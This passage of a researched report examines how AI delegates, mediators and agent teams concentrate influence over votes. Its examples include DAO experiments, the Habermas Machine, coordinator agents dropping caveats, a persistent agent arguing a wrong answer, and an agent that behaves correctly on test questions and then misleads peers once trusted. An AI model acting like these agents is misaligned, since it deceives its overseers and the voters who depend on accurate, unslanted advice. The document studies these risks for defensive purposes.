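Only 38 members ever voted with more than 100 delegations, though delegations became more concentrated over time. Removing all delegated votes would have left 84.9% of results unchanged, but nearly a thousand proposals would have had a different outcome. This calculation assumes that people who delegated would otherwise not have voted.

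The powerful delegates showed some restraint. They reversed results only about a third as often as they could have, and tended to side with the majority more often as they gained delegations. Kling and colleagues credit careful choice of delegates, public voting and the threat of losing delegations. They suspect that people also felt social pressure not to block a proposal on their own. An AI delegate's votes can be just as public, and its delegations just as easy to withdraw, but it is hard to see what would replace the social pressure. Kling and colleagues see no reason to assume that the restraint would last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) adds that a balanced distribution of power is just as desirable when powerful delegates behave responsibly.

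Delegates' voting records did not closely match those of the people they represented. Before one member delegated to another, the two had voted the same way on 61% of proposals, compared with 51% for two random members. An AI that learned its user's preferences well could match that user's votes more often, which is one of the strongest arguments for AI delegates.

### When better delegates make worse decisions

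People may also delegate because they think someone else knows more. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, studied whether this helps a group choose the correct one of two answers. In their simplest example, a central member is right 80% of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. If everyone else delegates to the central member, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is. If they all vote directly, a group of nine is right 88% of the time and a group of 101 more than 99.9%. Although each member delegates to a better judge, the group loses the benefit of combining many separate judgements.

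Kahng and colleagues then proved that smarter local rules, under which people decide whether to delegate by looking only at their own contacts, can't fully solve this problem. No such rule can beat direct voting by a fixed margin in some large groups without doing substantially worse than direct voting in others. Suppose a rule tells people to delegate, at least sometimes, when one of their four contacts is more competent than they are. In some networks, thousands of people are in that situation and share the same more competent contact, so many of them may delegate to that person without being able to see that the others are doing the same.

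This result concerns the worst possible networks. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which local delegation does help, including in groups where everybody knows everybody. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) shows that delegation does no harm in a large group if the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks toward zero as the group grows and the average competence behind the votes rises by at least a fixed amount. Golub and Jackson's condition for accurate averaging likewise requires the largest influence weight to shrink toward zero. A popular AI delegate could easily violate this requirement, since software can accept a million delegations as readily as ten. Kahng and colleagues avoid the problem with a centrally applied cap on delegations.

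Spreading votes over many delegates isn't always enough to keep a group's decisions accurate. Gilbert and colleagues studied what happens when people choose delegates before some public news arrives, such as a security report that may be accurate or misleading. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60% of the time in either case, while delegates are right 90% of the time if the report is accurate and 40% if it is misleading. If the two cases are equally likely, the delegates average 65%. A large group that votes directly is almost always right. If everyone delegates, even to hundreds of delegates, the group is almost always right after an accurate report and almost always wrong after a misleading one. Its overall chance of being right falls to about 50%, even though the delegates are more accurate on average than the voters.

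### The votes that AI delegates have held

AI delegates have an obvious use in DAOs, online organisations governed by token votes, because few members take part. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research that found average participation was 6.3% and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of voting power. It also finds that no current DAO limits the share of voting power that AI agents may hold.

The largest experiment with published details was at Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain network. In September 2024 it delegated 7 million of its treasury's ARB tokens for one year to a public voting pool run by Event Horizon. Small token holders could vote inside the pool, which then cast all its votes as one. Event Horizon reported that only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months, though it had predicted a few thousand. It then offered AI agents that voted for users who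 had answered a few questions about their preferences, and the number of voters rose to about 150 within two weeks. Event Horizon acknowledged that it couldn't be certain each agent belonged to a different person.

The 7 million ARB made the pool the DAO's 19th-largest delegate. This was about 2% of the DAO's delegated voting power, which Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* lists as 320 million for March 2025. A separate group held the tokens for the DAO and could veto the pool's votes. Event Horizon also offered to abstain whenever its votes were likely to decide a contested proposal, a rule under which an agent's votes would almost never change an outcome.

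The original mandate did not mention AI agents. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked members in May 2025 to approve the change and reconsider how many votes the pool should have. One delegate objected that the DAO was already struggling to reach its quorum (the minimum turnout for a valid vote) and could not do without 7 million reliable votes. The pool's votes could therefore help a proposal reach quorum even when they didn't decide the outcome. According to an update under the proposal, members nevertheless cut the pool's delegation to 100,000 ARB, leaving it with about 0.03% of delegated votes. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, describes the delegation as expiring without renewal around September 2025, but nearly all of it had already gone by then.

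On the Polkadot network, a foundation lent votes to twelve delegates from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026 (dates from Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* page). Two of the delegates, Cybergov and GoverNoun, were AI agents. According to yay.oi (2025), in *DecentralizedVoices*, each AI agent received 200,000 DOT tokens' worth of votes, a tenth of what each of seven human groups received. Together, the two agents had under 3% of the votes the foundation lent.

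Cybergov voted by itself. Its developer, Karim, describes in the application *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* how three language models assess each proposal, one prioritising growth, one treasury health and one security. The system abstains unless at least two of them agree on yes or no. *Cybergov V0*, a later technical account, explains that software then submits the vote and publishes its reasons, along with a record that lets outsiders check which inputs and code produced them. Anyone can request a new vote through a public issue tracker.

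Arbitrum's pool and the Polkadot agents each got their votes from an institution rather than through chains of personal trust like Dev's. The institution controlled those votes and could take them back in one decision. If thousands of individuals each delegated to an AI, they would have to withdraw their votes separately.

### How separate assistants can vote as a bloc

Cybergov's use of three models rests on an old argument about juries. If each model is right more often than not and they judge independently, a majority should be right more often than any one model. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

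The same arithmetic applies when people keep their votes and ask their own assistants for advice. Suppose 101 people each follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time:

| How the assistants' errors relate | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | More than 99.9% |
| Identical on half of the questions, independent on the rest | 90% |
| Always identical | 80% |

Shared answers also create voting power. If 20 of the 101 people follow one model and the other 81 vote independently by tossing a coin, the 20 votes decide the result 97% of the time. If all 101 voted by tossing a coin, each person's vote would decide the result 8% of the time. The 20 people may not know one another, and because they have delegated nothing, no register of delegations would list them as a bloc. The company that trains the model could still move all 20 votes together by changing its answer,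 and so could somebody who learns how to word a proposal so that the model approves it. In the application, Karim acknowledged that people might write proposals to manipulate Cybergov's models, but left open what to do about it.

Using different models doesn't fully protect against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many pairs of models on two collections of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection, where chance would give 13%, and 60% of the time on the other. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

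*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The contrast may overstate how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because some errors are unavoidable. Two forecasters who correctly give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be off by the same amount.

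A test on legal questions shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but a group can rely on the best model only if it knows which one that is. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

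Many votes concern preferences, which have no correct answer. Event Horizon argued that 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy to their users' preferences would be better than ten people voting by hand. That depends on which way the errors go. Suppose 4,500 of the 10,000 users favour a proposal, 5,500 oppose it, and the agents are 90% accurate, so 1,000 of them vote the wrong way. If the errors are a random tenth of each side, 4,600 agents vote yes and the proposal still fails. If all 1,000 errors turn a no into a yes, 5,500 vote yes and it passes.

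AI delegates could realistically make errors that lean one way. In *Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) put real Swiss referendum questions to leading models. Grok and Mistral voted no on 83–94% of them, regardless of the political direction of the change. Mistral approved 17% of proposals when asked in German and 82% when asked in Romansh, so German- and Romansh-speaking users of the same model could form opposing blocs. The models were not answering on behalf of any particular user. An assistant given its user's views should lean less, but it may still lean on questions where the user hasn't expressed a preference.

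The voting rule can reduce the damage from errors that AI delegates share. *Generative AI voting* (2026), which considers AI assistants representing people who would otherwise abstain, concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. Shared errors are most dangerous when a narrow majority decides the whole outcome, as in the example of 10,000 agents.

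### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also shape a decision without casting or recommending a vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that writes statements for a group to endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

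1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A simulated election, in which everyone has equal weight and near-identical drafts can't split the vote, selects the most acceptable ones.
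4. The people rank the statements they receive, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements, the people rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A question takes about 15 minutes. Across the experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part.

The researchers also had one person in each of 75 groups act as a mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms experienced mediators.

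Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of cases. To check that people weren't just favouring the later version, the researchers had the system write some revisions without the critiques, and groups ranked these lower.

Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a 4–1 split counts as 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity increased from 23% to 39%. Groups in which people only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. When human mediators beat the AI, their groups converged similarly, which suggests that mediation itself caused much of the convergence.

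### Who can check the mediator

The participants never talk to one another and learn about each other's opinions only through the machine. This puts it at the centre of a star network, with the greatest possible betweenness. Tessler and colleagues therefore checked whether it favoured anyone. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and a measure based on the meaning of the text gave them a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, after the critiques had given dissenters a chance to object. People's own views still moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, than toward the minority, which grew in 20–26%.

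The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. Many groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinions shifted in a common direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% and support for making asylum easier from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

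This pattern could mean that people in separate groups found the same arguments persuasive. A bias in the mediator would also produce it, since one system wrote for every group. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by checking whether groups whose statements leaned further toward one side also moved further that way, and found no significant relationship (P = 0.152). That is somewhat reassuring, but a mediator might persuade through its choice of reasons without taking a more extreme position. A comparison with groups that discussed the same questions without the AI would have been a better test, but the assembly had no such groups.

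Participants can only partly check the mediator's work. Ana can tell if the statement misrepresents her opinion and say so in her critique, but not if it leaves out Ben's best argument, because she never read that argument. Ben can't tell whether it would have persuaded her. People who attend a meeting summarised by Microsoft's Facilitator can check more, because they heard the discussion.

Later criticism has focused more on what the format leaves out than on bias. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who communicate privately with a mediator can't see each other's body language or get to know each other. Their system also doesn't check facts, so a well-mediated group can agree on something false.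 The researchers recommend using it only as part of a larger process with carefully selected participants.

AI mediation still has considerable benefits. Citizens' assemblies are expensive and small, and confident speakers can dominate them. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, gives each opinion equal weight in its simulated election, and lets people say privately what they might not say in front of a group. In principle, it could serve hundreds of people at once, although the experiments used groups of five.

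### Power over the options and power over the votes

The Banzhaf index gives a mediator or summariser no power, because it casts no votes. But an agent that controls what people vote on can decide the result. Suppose the residents are now considering solar panels as well, and their preferences are:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Roof | Lift | Panels |
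| Three | Lift | Panels | Roof |
| Three | Panels | Roof | Lift |

The residents prefer the roof to the lift, the lift to the panels, and the panels to the roof, each by six votes to three. If the agent summarises a long discussion as a choice between two options, it determines which one wins by choosing which option to drop. Every resident still votes freely, and an audit of the count would find nothing wrong.

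The residents can limit this kind of power by rejecting both options, asking for the third or voting against whatever the summary favours, whereas a delegate's votes count even if everyone else thinks they are mistaken. However, people know when they have delegated a vote and can take it back, but they may never learn that a summary left something out.

An agent can have both a vote and influence over how other members vote. SKAI, the AI on the board of Kazakhstan's state fund, has one vote in eight. If five votes carry a motion and everyone votes independently, it decides 27% of motions, the same as any other member. If three other members always follow its analysis, SKAI effectively controls four votes, even though nobody has delegated a vote to it. It then decides the result unless all four remaining members vote no, which means it decides 15 cases out of 16, or 94%. The delegate with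 four votes out of nine has the same power.

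## Teams of AI agents that advise or act for people

An analysis like SKAI's can come from a single model or from a multi-agent system, a team of AI agents that divide up the work and combine their answers. Readers of the team's output usually see one adviser, but the team has its own influence network. An agent's position in that network can affect a vote even if the voters never see the team.

### Four common arrangements

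| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Who produces the result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with workers | A coordinator splits up the task, gives each worker a part and combines what comes back | The coordinator |
| Chain | Each agent works from what the previous one produced | The last agent |
| Fully connected debate | All agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds | The whole team, for example by majority |
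| Final judge | Agents answer separately, and one more agent reads all the answers and decides | The judge |

A coordinator and its workers form a star, and a debate links every agent to every other. A judge that only reads the other agents' messages has no outgoing links within the team, so its betweenness there is zero. But if we count the person who receives the result, every path from the other agents to that person runs through the judge. The last agent in a chain is in a similar position, except that it can use only what the earlier agents pass on.

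Real systems combine these arrangements. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), for instance, uses a "representative agent" instructed to merge all the other agents' answers into one conclusion. Having agents check each other's work seems to help, since *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that arrangements with a verification step contain errors better than agents working independently.

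A person can set a team's question, approve its steps or only read its result. Hemmatian and colleagues distinguish a gatekeeper, who controls what passes into and out of the team, from a supervisor, who checks its output for mistakes. They expect a group to do badly if it has one when it needs the other. Either job is harder when the team is hidden from the person, who may not even know how many agents contributed. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that the A2A protocol lets agents give each other work without revealing their plans, tools or prompts.

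### From one agent's edit to a residents' vote

Suppose Ana asks a team of agents whether the residents should buy the roof or the lift. One worker prices the roof at 100,000 euros. Another prices the lift at 90,000, assuming the ground under the shaft is firm, which nobody has tested. The coordinator writes a one-page recommendation that gives both prices but leaves out the condition. Ana forwards it to the other eight residents, who vote for the lift, the cheaper option.

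The coordinator is linked to only one person, yet its edit reaches all nine voters. The worker did its job properly, but its warning reached only the coordinator, and even a careful resident would find nothing wrong with the page.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, measured how often coordinating agents leave out caveats. In one test, an agent chaired a simulated British parliamentary inquiry and wrote a report from the written evidence. The researchers had attached two limitations, such as a small sample or a narrow scope, to one claim from each of two witnesses. When chairs cited these claims, they left out both limitations 20–65% of the time, depending on the model. In another test, an agent acting as a judge could check lawyers' statements against the record, and it repeated a planted false fact in only 2.9% of rulings. A coordinator may therefore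 be much better at catching a checkable error than at passing on a caveat.

Adding a second agent to make the final decision may not help much. In a third test, one agent read four reviews of a scientific paper and made a recommendation, then a second agent with the same material made the final decision. The researchers had three vague reviews argue against the real conference's decision and one detailed review argue for it. The final decision followed the vague majority in 20–71% of cases, depending on the model. Models that saw only the paper also often disagreed with the conference, so the reviews account for only part of this rate, an average of 17 percentage points.

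The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. It may have deferred to the first, or the two may have judged the same material alike because they ran on the same model. Reminding the agents of their duties cut the rate at which they followed a majority whose reviews were vague from 48% to 28%, and a majority whose reviews were detailed from 99% to 91%.

The instructions given to the deciding agent can change the outcome even when that agent receives all the evidence. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They replayed the same case reports and risk assessments in every run and changed only the prompts for the chair and its deputy. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs with a neutral prompt, 93% with an autocratic one and 2% with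 an avoidant one. It planned surgery in at least 88% of runs under every prompt, so the prompts mostly changed the timing of surgery.

Much of the effect came from the chair following instructions, because the autocratic prompt told it to rule quickly and the avoidant one told it to prefer not operating. But prompts that described only a personality still produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. Whoever writes the chair's prompt can therefore influence a decision without changing the evidence.

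Running such a team several times to check it would be misleading for a doctor here, because a chair that chooses to operate 93% of the time regardless of the case will do so three times in a row about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that the autocratic and avoidant prompts made repeated runs agree more often, but hardly more than chance would predict.

### One persistent agent in a team

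In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues studied teams in which one agent persistently defended a wrong answer. The teams answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged arguments and reported how likely they thought it was that each option was correct.

The researchers then fitted the reported beliefs with a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which members keep some attachment to their starting opinions. Across six language models and both sets of questions, it explained 85–98% of the variation. When fitted only to rounds up to the seventh, it still explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three. That is a good fit for such a simple model, though opinions usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last few easier to predict.

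The fit was worst for the smallest language model, which had 14 billion parameters. This may help explain why Dhayalkar, who used even smaller models, found many exchanges that averaging can't reproduce.

To measure the persistent agent's influence, Abedini and colleagues used questions that the ordinary agents all answered correctly without it. They counted how often an ordinary agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In teams of six, this happened 65% of the time when the persistent agent was at the centre of a star, 33% when all the agents were linked to each other, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star.

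The fitted model also predicts when a larger team is safer. Suppose ordinary agents start at 0 and give a weight of 0.2 to that starting opinion and 0.8 to the average of the agents they hear, while the persistent agent stays at 1. The formulas in the paper then give these average opinions for the ordinary agents:

| Position of the persistent agent | Team of 6 | Team of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.80 | 0.80 |
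| Fully connected team | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Edge of a star | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Adding agents weakens the persistent agent's influence unless it is at the centre, where every new agent receives messages only from it. In the experiments, increasing the team from four agents to eight also generally reduced the damage, but the persistent agent still had an advantage at the centre.

Abedini and colleagues also tried adjusting how much the agents trust one another. The owner of the system tests the agents on questions with known answers and gives each one a trust score. The score appears next to the agent's messages, and the other agents have instructions to give more weight to messages with high scores. In one version, the owner sets the scores from ten test questions and then leaves them alone. In another, the owner updates them on a random fifth of the later questions. The table averages the published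 results for five models:

| Persistent agent's behaviour | Trust scores | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong throughout | None | 22% |
| Wrong throughout | Set from ten test questions | 7% |
| Wrong throughout | Updated later only | 12% |
| Right in the test, wrong afterwards | Set from ten test questions | 73% |
| Right in the test, wrong afterwards | Set from the test and updated later | 22% |

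Trust scores worked well against an agent that was always wrong, but fixed scores made results much worse when an agent earned trust first and then abused it. Continuing to update the scores repaired most of that damage, but only brought average performance back to the level without trust scores. Two models did better than that level and three did worse. The test was deliberately hard, since the agent knew when the test questions would come.

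The scheme also requires questions with known answers, so an owner could test agents on the price of a lift but not on whether the residents should want one. It gives the owner more control over the team than any agent has, because the owner sets how much weight each agent gives to every other.

### How much disagreement changes an agent's mind

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) measured how many peers have to disagree with an agent before it changes its answer. They gave a model a yes-or-no question, showed it its own earlier answer and those of its ten peers, and asked for a final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while ChatGPT-4o-mini switched at about 40–50%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may not apply to current teams.

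The threshold also depended on the question and the direction of the change. When the question was about Gemini's attitude to a topic, it took 63% disagreement to move Gemini from yes to no and 93% to move it from no to yes. When the question was about values, it took 85% to move Gemini from yes to no and 63% to move it from no to yes.

These thresholds suggest another reason why the agent at the centre of a star is powerful. In a fully connected team of eleven, an agent with a threshold just above 70% would be swayed only if at least eight of its ten peers disagreed with it, so one persistent agent couldn't sway it alone. A worker in a star hears only the coordinator, so if the coordinator disagrees, the worker faces 100% disagreement. However, the study always used ten peers in these tests, and an agent may react differently to a single peer.

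Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then put 100 Gemini agents on ten networks. One was fully connected, and most of the others gave each agent about 19 links but arranged them differently. The question was whether the agent felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. They gave a random 20% of the agents one answer and the rest the other, and ran each set-up ten times.

When the minority said yes, every network reached unanimity in every run, usually within four or five rounds. When the minority said no, the result depended heavily on how the agents were connected. A lattice, in which agents are linked only to near neighbours, always reached unanimity, in 4.8 rounds on average. Two networks with high betweenness reached it in only four or five runs out of ten and took more than 14 rounds. The fully connected network and two others never reached it.

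The thresholds probably explain the failure of the fully connected network. Each agent in the minority saw 80 of its 99 peers disagree, or 81%, but agents answering "no" to this kind of question switched only when about 85% or more of their peers disagreed. Every agent saw nearly the same split, so none had enough reason to switch. On the lattice, some agents in the minority happened to have hardly any neighbours who agreed with them. Once they switched, their neighbours still in the minority had even less support. Agents answering "yes" switched at well below 81% disagreement, which is why the network made no difference in the other case.

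Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed the minority at random and let every agent change its answer, so their comparison doesn't show what one persistent agent could do from a chosen position. They found that a fully connected team, which would dilute one persistent agent's influence, can also preserve a disagreement indefinitely.

### When the hub is a person

Ana could also coordinate the agents herself instead of having another agent do it. If Hemmatian and colleagues' conjecture about the two kinds of hub is right, this would be slower but more accountable. They add that designers could stop an AI hub from settling too early by deliberately preserving different approaches. The conjecture draws on studies of all-human and all-AI groups, in which tightly linked groups tend to do well on easy problems and loosely linked groups on hard ones.

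They also conjecture that a person who directs many agents becomes a bottleneck for checking their work. Ana might read five agents' reports in an evening, but with fifty she would probably ask another agent for a summary. That agent would be the real hub, though Ana would still sign the recommendation. Hemmatian and colleagues warn that someone in this position may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They suggest human-paced checkpoints, so that the agents can't all agree before people have begun to consider the alternatives. This too is an idea for experiments to test.

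Unlike a person, an AI agent can hold several positions in a network at once. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that operators can copy agents at will, so a few near-identical ones can spread through a network and reduce its diversity. The same model might be the researcher, the critic and the judge in one team. In a debate among five agents with equal influence weights, a model that runs four of them has 80% of the total weight.

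Running agents on the same model also weakens checking. Suppose a worker gets one report in ten wrong and a checker catches 80% of those mistakes. Two reports in a hundred would still be wrong. If the checker runs on the same model as the worker and can't detect half of the worker's mistakes, but catches 80% of the rest, six in a hundred would be wrong. Both teams have the same number of agents and the same links between them.

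### Networks that agents form themselves

Developers design most teams, but agents can also choose their own contacts. In a simulation in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents proposed and accepted links, and a few of them became highly connected. The best-known real example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, where people can watch but are not supposed to post.

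Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, analysed its first twelve days. They linked two accounts when one commented on the other's post, which gave a network of 14,067 accounts. The average account received comments from about eight others, while the most popular received them from 423. The most active commenter commented on posts by 3,473 others. None of the top 20 accounts for receiving comments was in the top 20 for writing them. Only about 1% of links ran both ways. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes.

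The true maximum could be higher, because the researchers could collect at most 100 comments per post. Other studies of Moltbook, including *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), also found activity and attention concentrated in a few accounts. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which looked at the network day by day, found no persistent "supernodes". The platform may have hubs every day, but which accounts are hubs may change over time.

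Having many links on Moltbook may not mean having much influence. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They found that in 65% of comment-post pairs, the comment neither supported nor disputed the post. More than 90% of post authors never returned to discussions they started. An agent that doesn't engage with what it reads and never looks at replies is unlikely to change its mind.

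The platform's instructions did change the agents' behaviour. Agents were set up to fetch a file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carry out the steps in it, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that redesigning this routine halved the number of daily posts. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the file. The people who ran the platform therefore held the most influential position, which was outside the network of comments.

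Agent networks built for work also have hubs, though not always such extreme ones. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) reports on 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, where agents register whom they trust. The median agent had five trust links, and the most connected had 39. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a network of 128,000 agents in *Behind EvoMap*, where agents share instructions for solving problems and earn credits for them. A small fraction of the agents earned most of the rewards, although 98% of the shared instructions were never reused by other agents. Agents could also easily manipulate the scores of their own contributions, so a high rank is poor evidence that an agent is useful or that others follow it.

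In these networks, hubs appeared within days without anybody assigning them. The data provide little evidence about human decisions, because they cover posts, links and rewards but no human choices. Price and colleagues couldn't be sure that every Moltbook account belonged to an agent, since the platform's checks were weak. A resident's assistant could in principle pick up an opinion about lifts from a Moltbook hub and repeat it as advice. Testing this would mean tracing a claim from the hub to the assistant, then comparing the votes of residents who heard it with those of residents who didn't.

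## Ways to measure and limit disproportionate influence

Tracing a claim from a Moltbook hub to an assistant, and then to a vote, would require records held by several companies. The usual measures of influence also require data split among companies. To estimate an influence weight, researchers need to know who reads whom and how much attention each reader gives each source. To measure an influence gap, they need to know who sees whose intentions and which side everyone is on. To calculate voting power, they need to know how many votes each member casts, how many votes are needed to win, and how much members tend to vote alike.

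A social platform logs what it showed each person, but not what they took in. Voting software records who delegated their vote to whom. If several residents privately ask the same model about the lift, only the company that runs the model could find out, and it has no reason to know that they belong to the same association.

### Why counting AI accounts is not enough

Counting bots is much easier than collecting all this, but their number can be a poor guide to their influence. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues estimated how far bots shifted opinion in three Twitter discussions, on a scale where 1 meant full support for Trump, Brexit or the Yellow Vests. In the discussion of the 2016 American presidential debate, bots made up only 0.5% of users, yet the estimated average opinion of persuadable users was 0.43 with the bots and 0.58 without them. In the Brexit discussion, 5.6% of users were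 bots, and they made almost no difference to the estimated average.

Counting the bots on each side would also have suggested the wrong direction of influence. In the debate data, 260 bots favoured Trump and 136 opposed him, but together they moved opinion against him. The bots opposing Trump posted more, with a median of 475 tweets compared with 318 for those favouring him.

### Removal tests

These figures come from a removal test, which re-estimates a group's decision without the agent and compares the two results. The researchers scored 2.4 million tweets with a neural network, mapped 5.4 million follower links and treated users with very extreme opinions as stubborn. In the model, everyone else's opinion settled at the average of the accounts they followed, weighted by how often those accounts posted.

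The result depends heavily on that weighting. When the researchers gave every user the same posting rate, the average without bots fell from 0.58 to 0.23, and the bots moved it by only 0.02, this time toward Trump. The assumption that ten posts count ten times as much as one therefore affected the average more than the bots did. The model also fitted this discussion worst, with a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and measured opinions, compared with 0.78 in each of the other two.

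The operator of a team of AI agents can measure one agent's influence by rerunning a decision with that agent replaced, but the result depends on the replacement. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate hard maths problems and measured what share of their changes of answer were for the worse. The share was 89% with three copies of a Llama model, and 90% when a different model replaced one copy and argued for a wrong answer. When that same outside model took part honestly, the share was 35%. The saboteur therefore looks almost harmless compared with a third Llama copy, but very damaging compared with an honest version of the same model.

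An organiser can't rerun a residents' meeting without the AI agent, but one who holds many meetings could estimate the agent's influence by switching it on in a random half of them and comparing the decisions. Hiding the agent's posts from half the people in one meeting would work less well, because the other half would pass on what they had read.

### Telling influence from similarity

Without random assignment, an agent's followers may agree with it for reasons unrelated to its influence. Suppose a housing estate has 100 people on upper floors, of whom 80% want a lift, and 100 on the ground floor, of whom 30% do. An agent that favours the lift changes nobody's mind, but 60% of the upstairs residents follow it and only 20% of those downstairs do. Among its followers, 68% want the lift, compared with 47% of everyone else, a gap of 21 points that the agent did not cause.

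*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that this problem is general, because data on who is linked to whom and what they did can't separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. In this example, adjusting for people's floors would solve it, but on a real platform nobody has a complete list of the traits that affect both whom people follow and what they think. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that such data are expensive to collect, and that connected people often share surroundings as well as traits. For example, two neighbours may both turn against the old roof because it leaked on both of them.

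### Which measure blocks which route

An AI agent can gain influence by several routes, and each of the common remedies addresses only some of them.

| Measure | Route it blocks | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Representative poll | False impressions of where the group stands | Persuasion by a hub, fake accounts counted in the poll |
| Adding or removing links | Majority illusions, dependence on one hub | Large numbers of accounts, shared models |
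| Judgments before discussion | Speaking first, pressure to conform | Private advice from the same model, control of the options |
| Caps and expiry for delegated votes | Accumulating votes | Copied ballots, slanted summaries |
| Different models | Errors that copies of one model share | Errors common to most models, a coordinator that omits evidence |
| Proof that accounts belong to people | Large numbers of fake accounts | Real people who post or vote as an AI suggests |
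| Labels | Hidden automation | Agents that people knowingly follow, advice that a person passes on |

### Showing everyone a representative poll

A poll that reflects the whole group corrects information gerrymandering and majority illusions without changing who talks to whom. The closest evidence comes from the voter game, where balanced polls kept the vote between two equal parties almost even.

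Showing everyone the full count avoids the sampling errors that small random polls would introduce for individual voters. If the two sides were tied and every player saw six names drawn at random from the 24, 64% of the polls would show one side ahead. Those errors would favour both parties equally on average, but they could still tip a single game.

In a game that rewards joining the winner, showing everyone a full count can turn a narrow lead into a wide one, even if the count is accurate. If one party has 13 members and the other 11, everyone in the smaller party sees that they are losing. The influence gap is then 1.08, larger than in any of the voter game's experiments, although nobody has arranged the links to favour either party. A full count also treats a thousand fake accounts as a thousand people unless somebody removes them first.

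### Adding and removing links

If a group can't show everybody the full count, it can change what particular members see. In the earlier example of the majority illusion, four residents who support the roof each see two opinions for the lift and one for the roof. Adding four links, so that each of them hears from one more roof supporter, would show them an even split and end the illusion.

Jana and Roy (2026), in *Complexity of Eliminating (Majority) Illusion in Directed Networks*, note that when links run one way, the number of links to add is always the sum of everyone's shortfalls. If opinions are changed instead of links, it is much harder to calculate the smallest number of people to persuade so that nobody is misled. That problem is NP-hard, even when the network is a grid.

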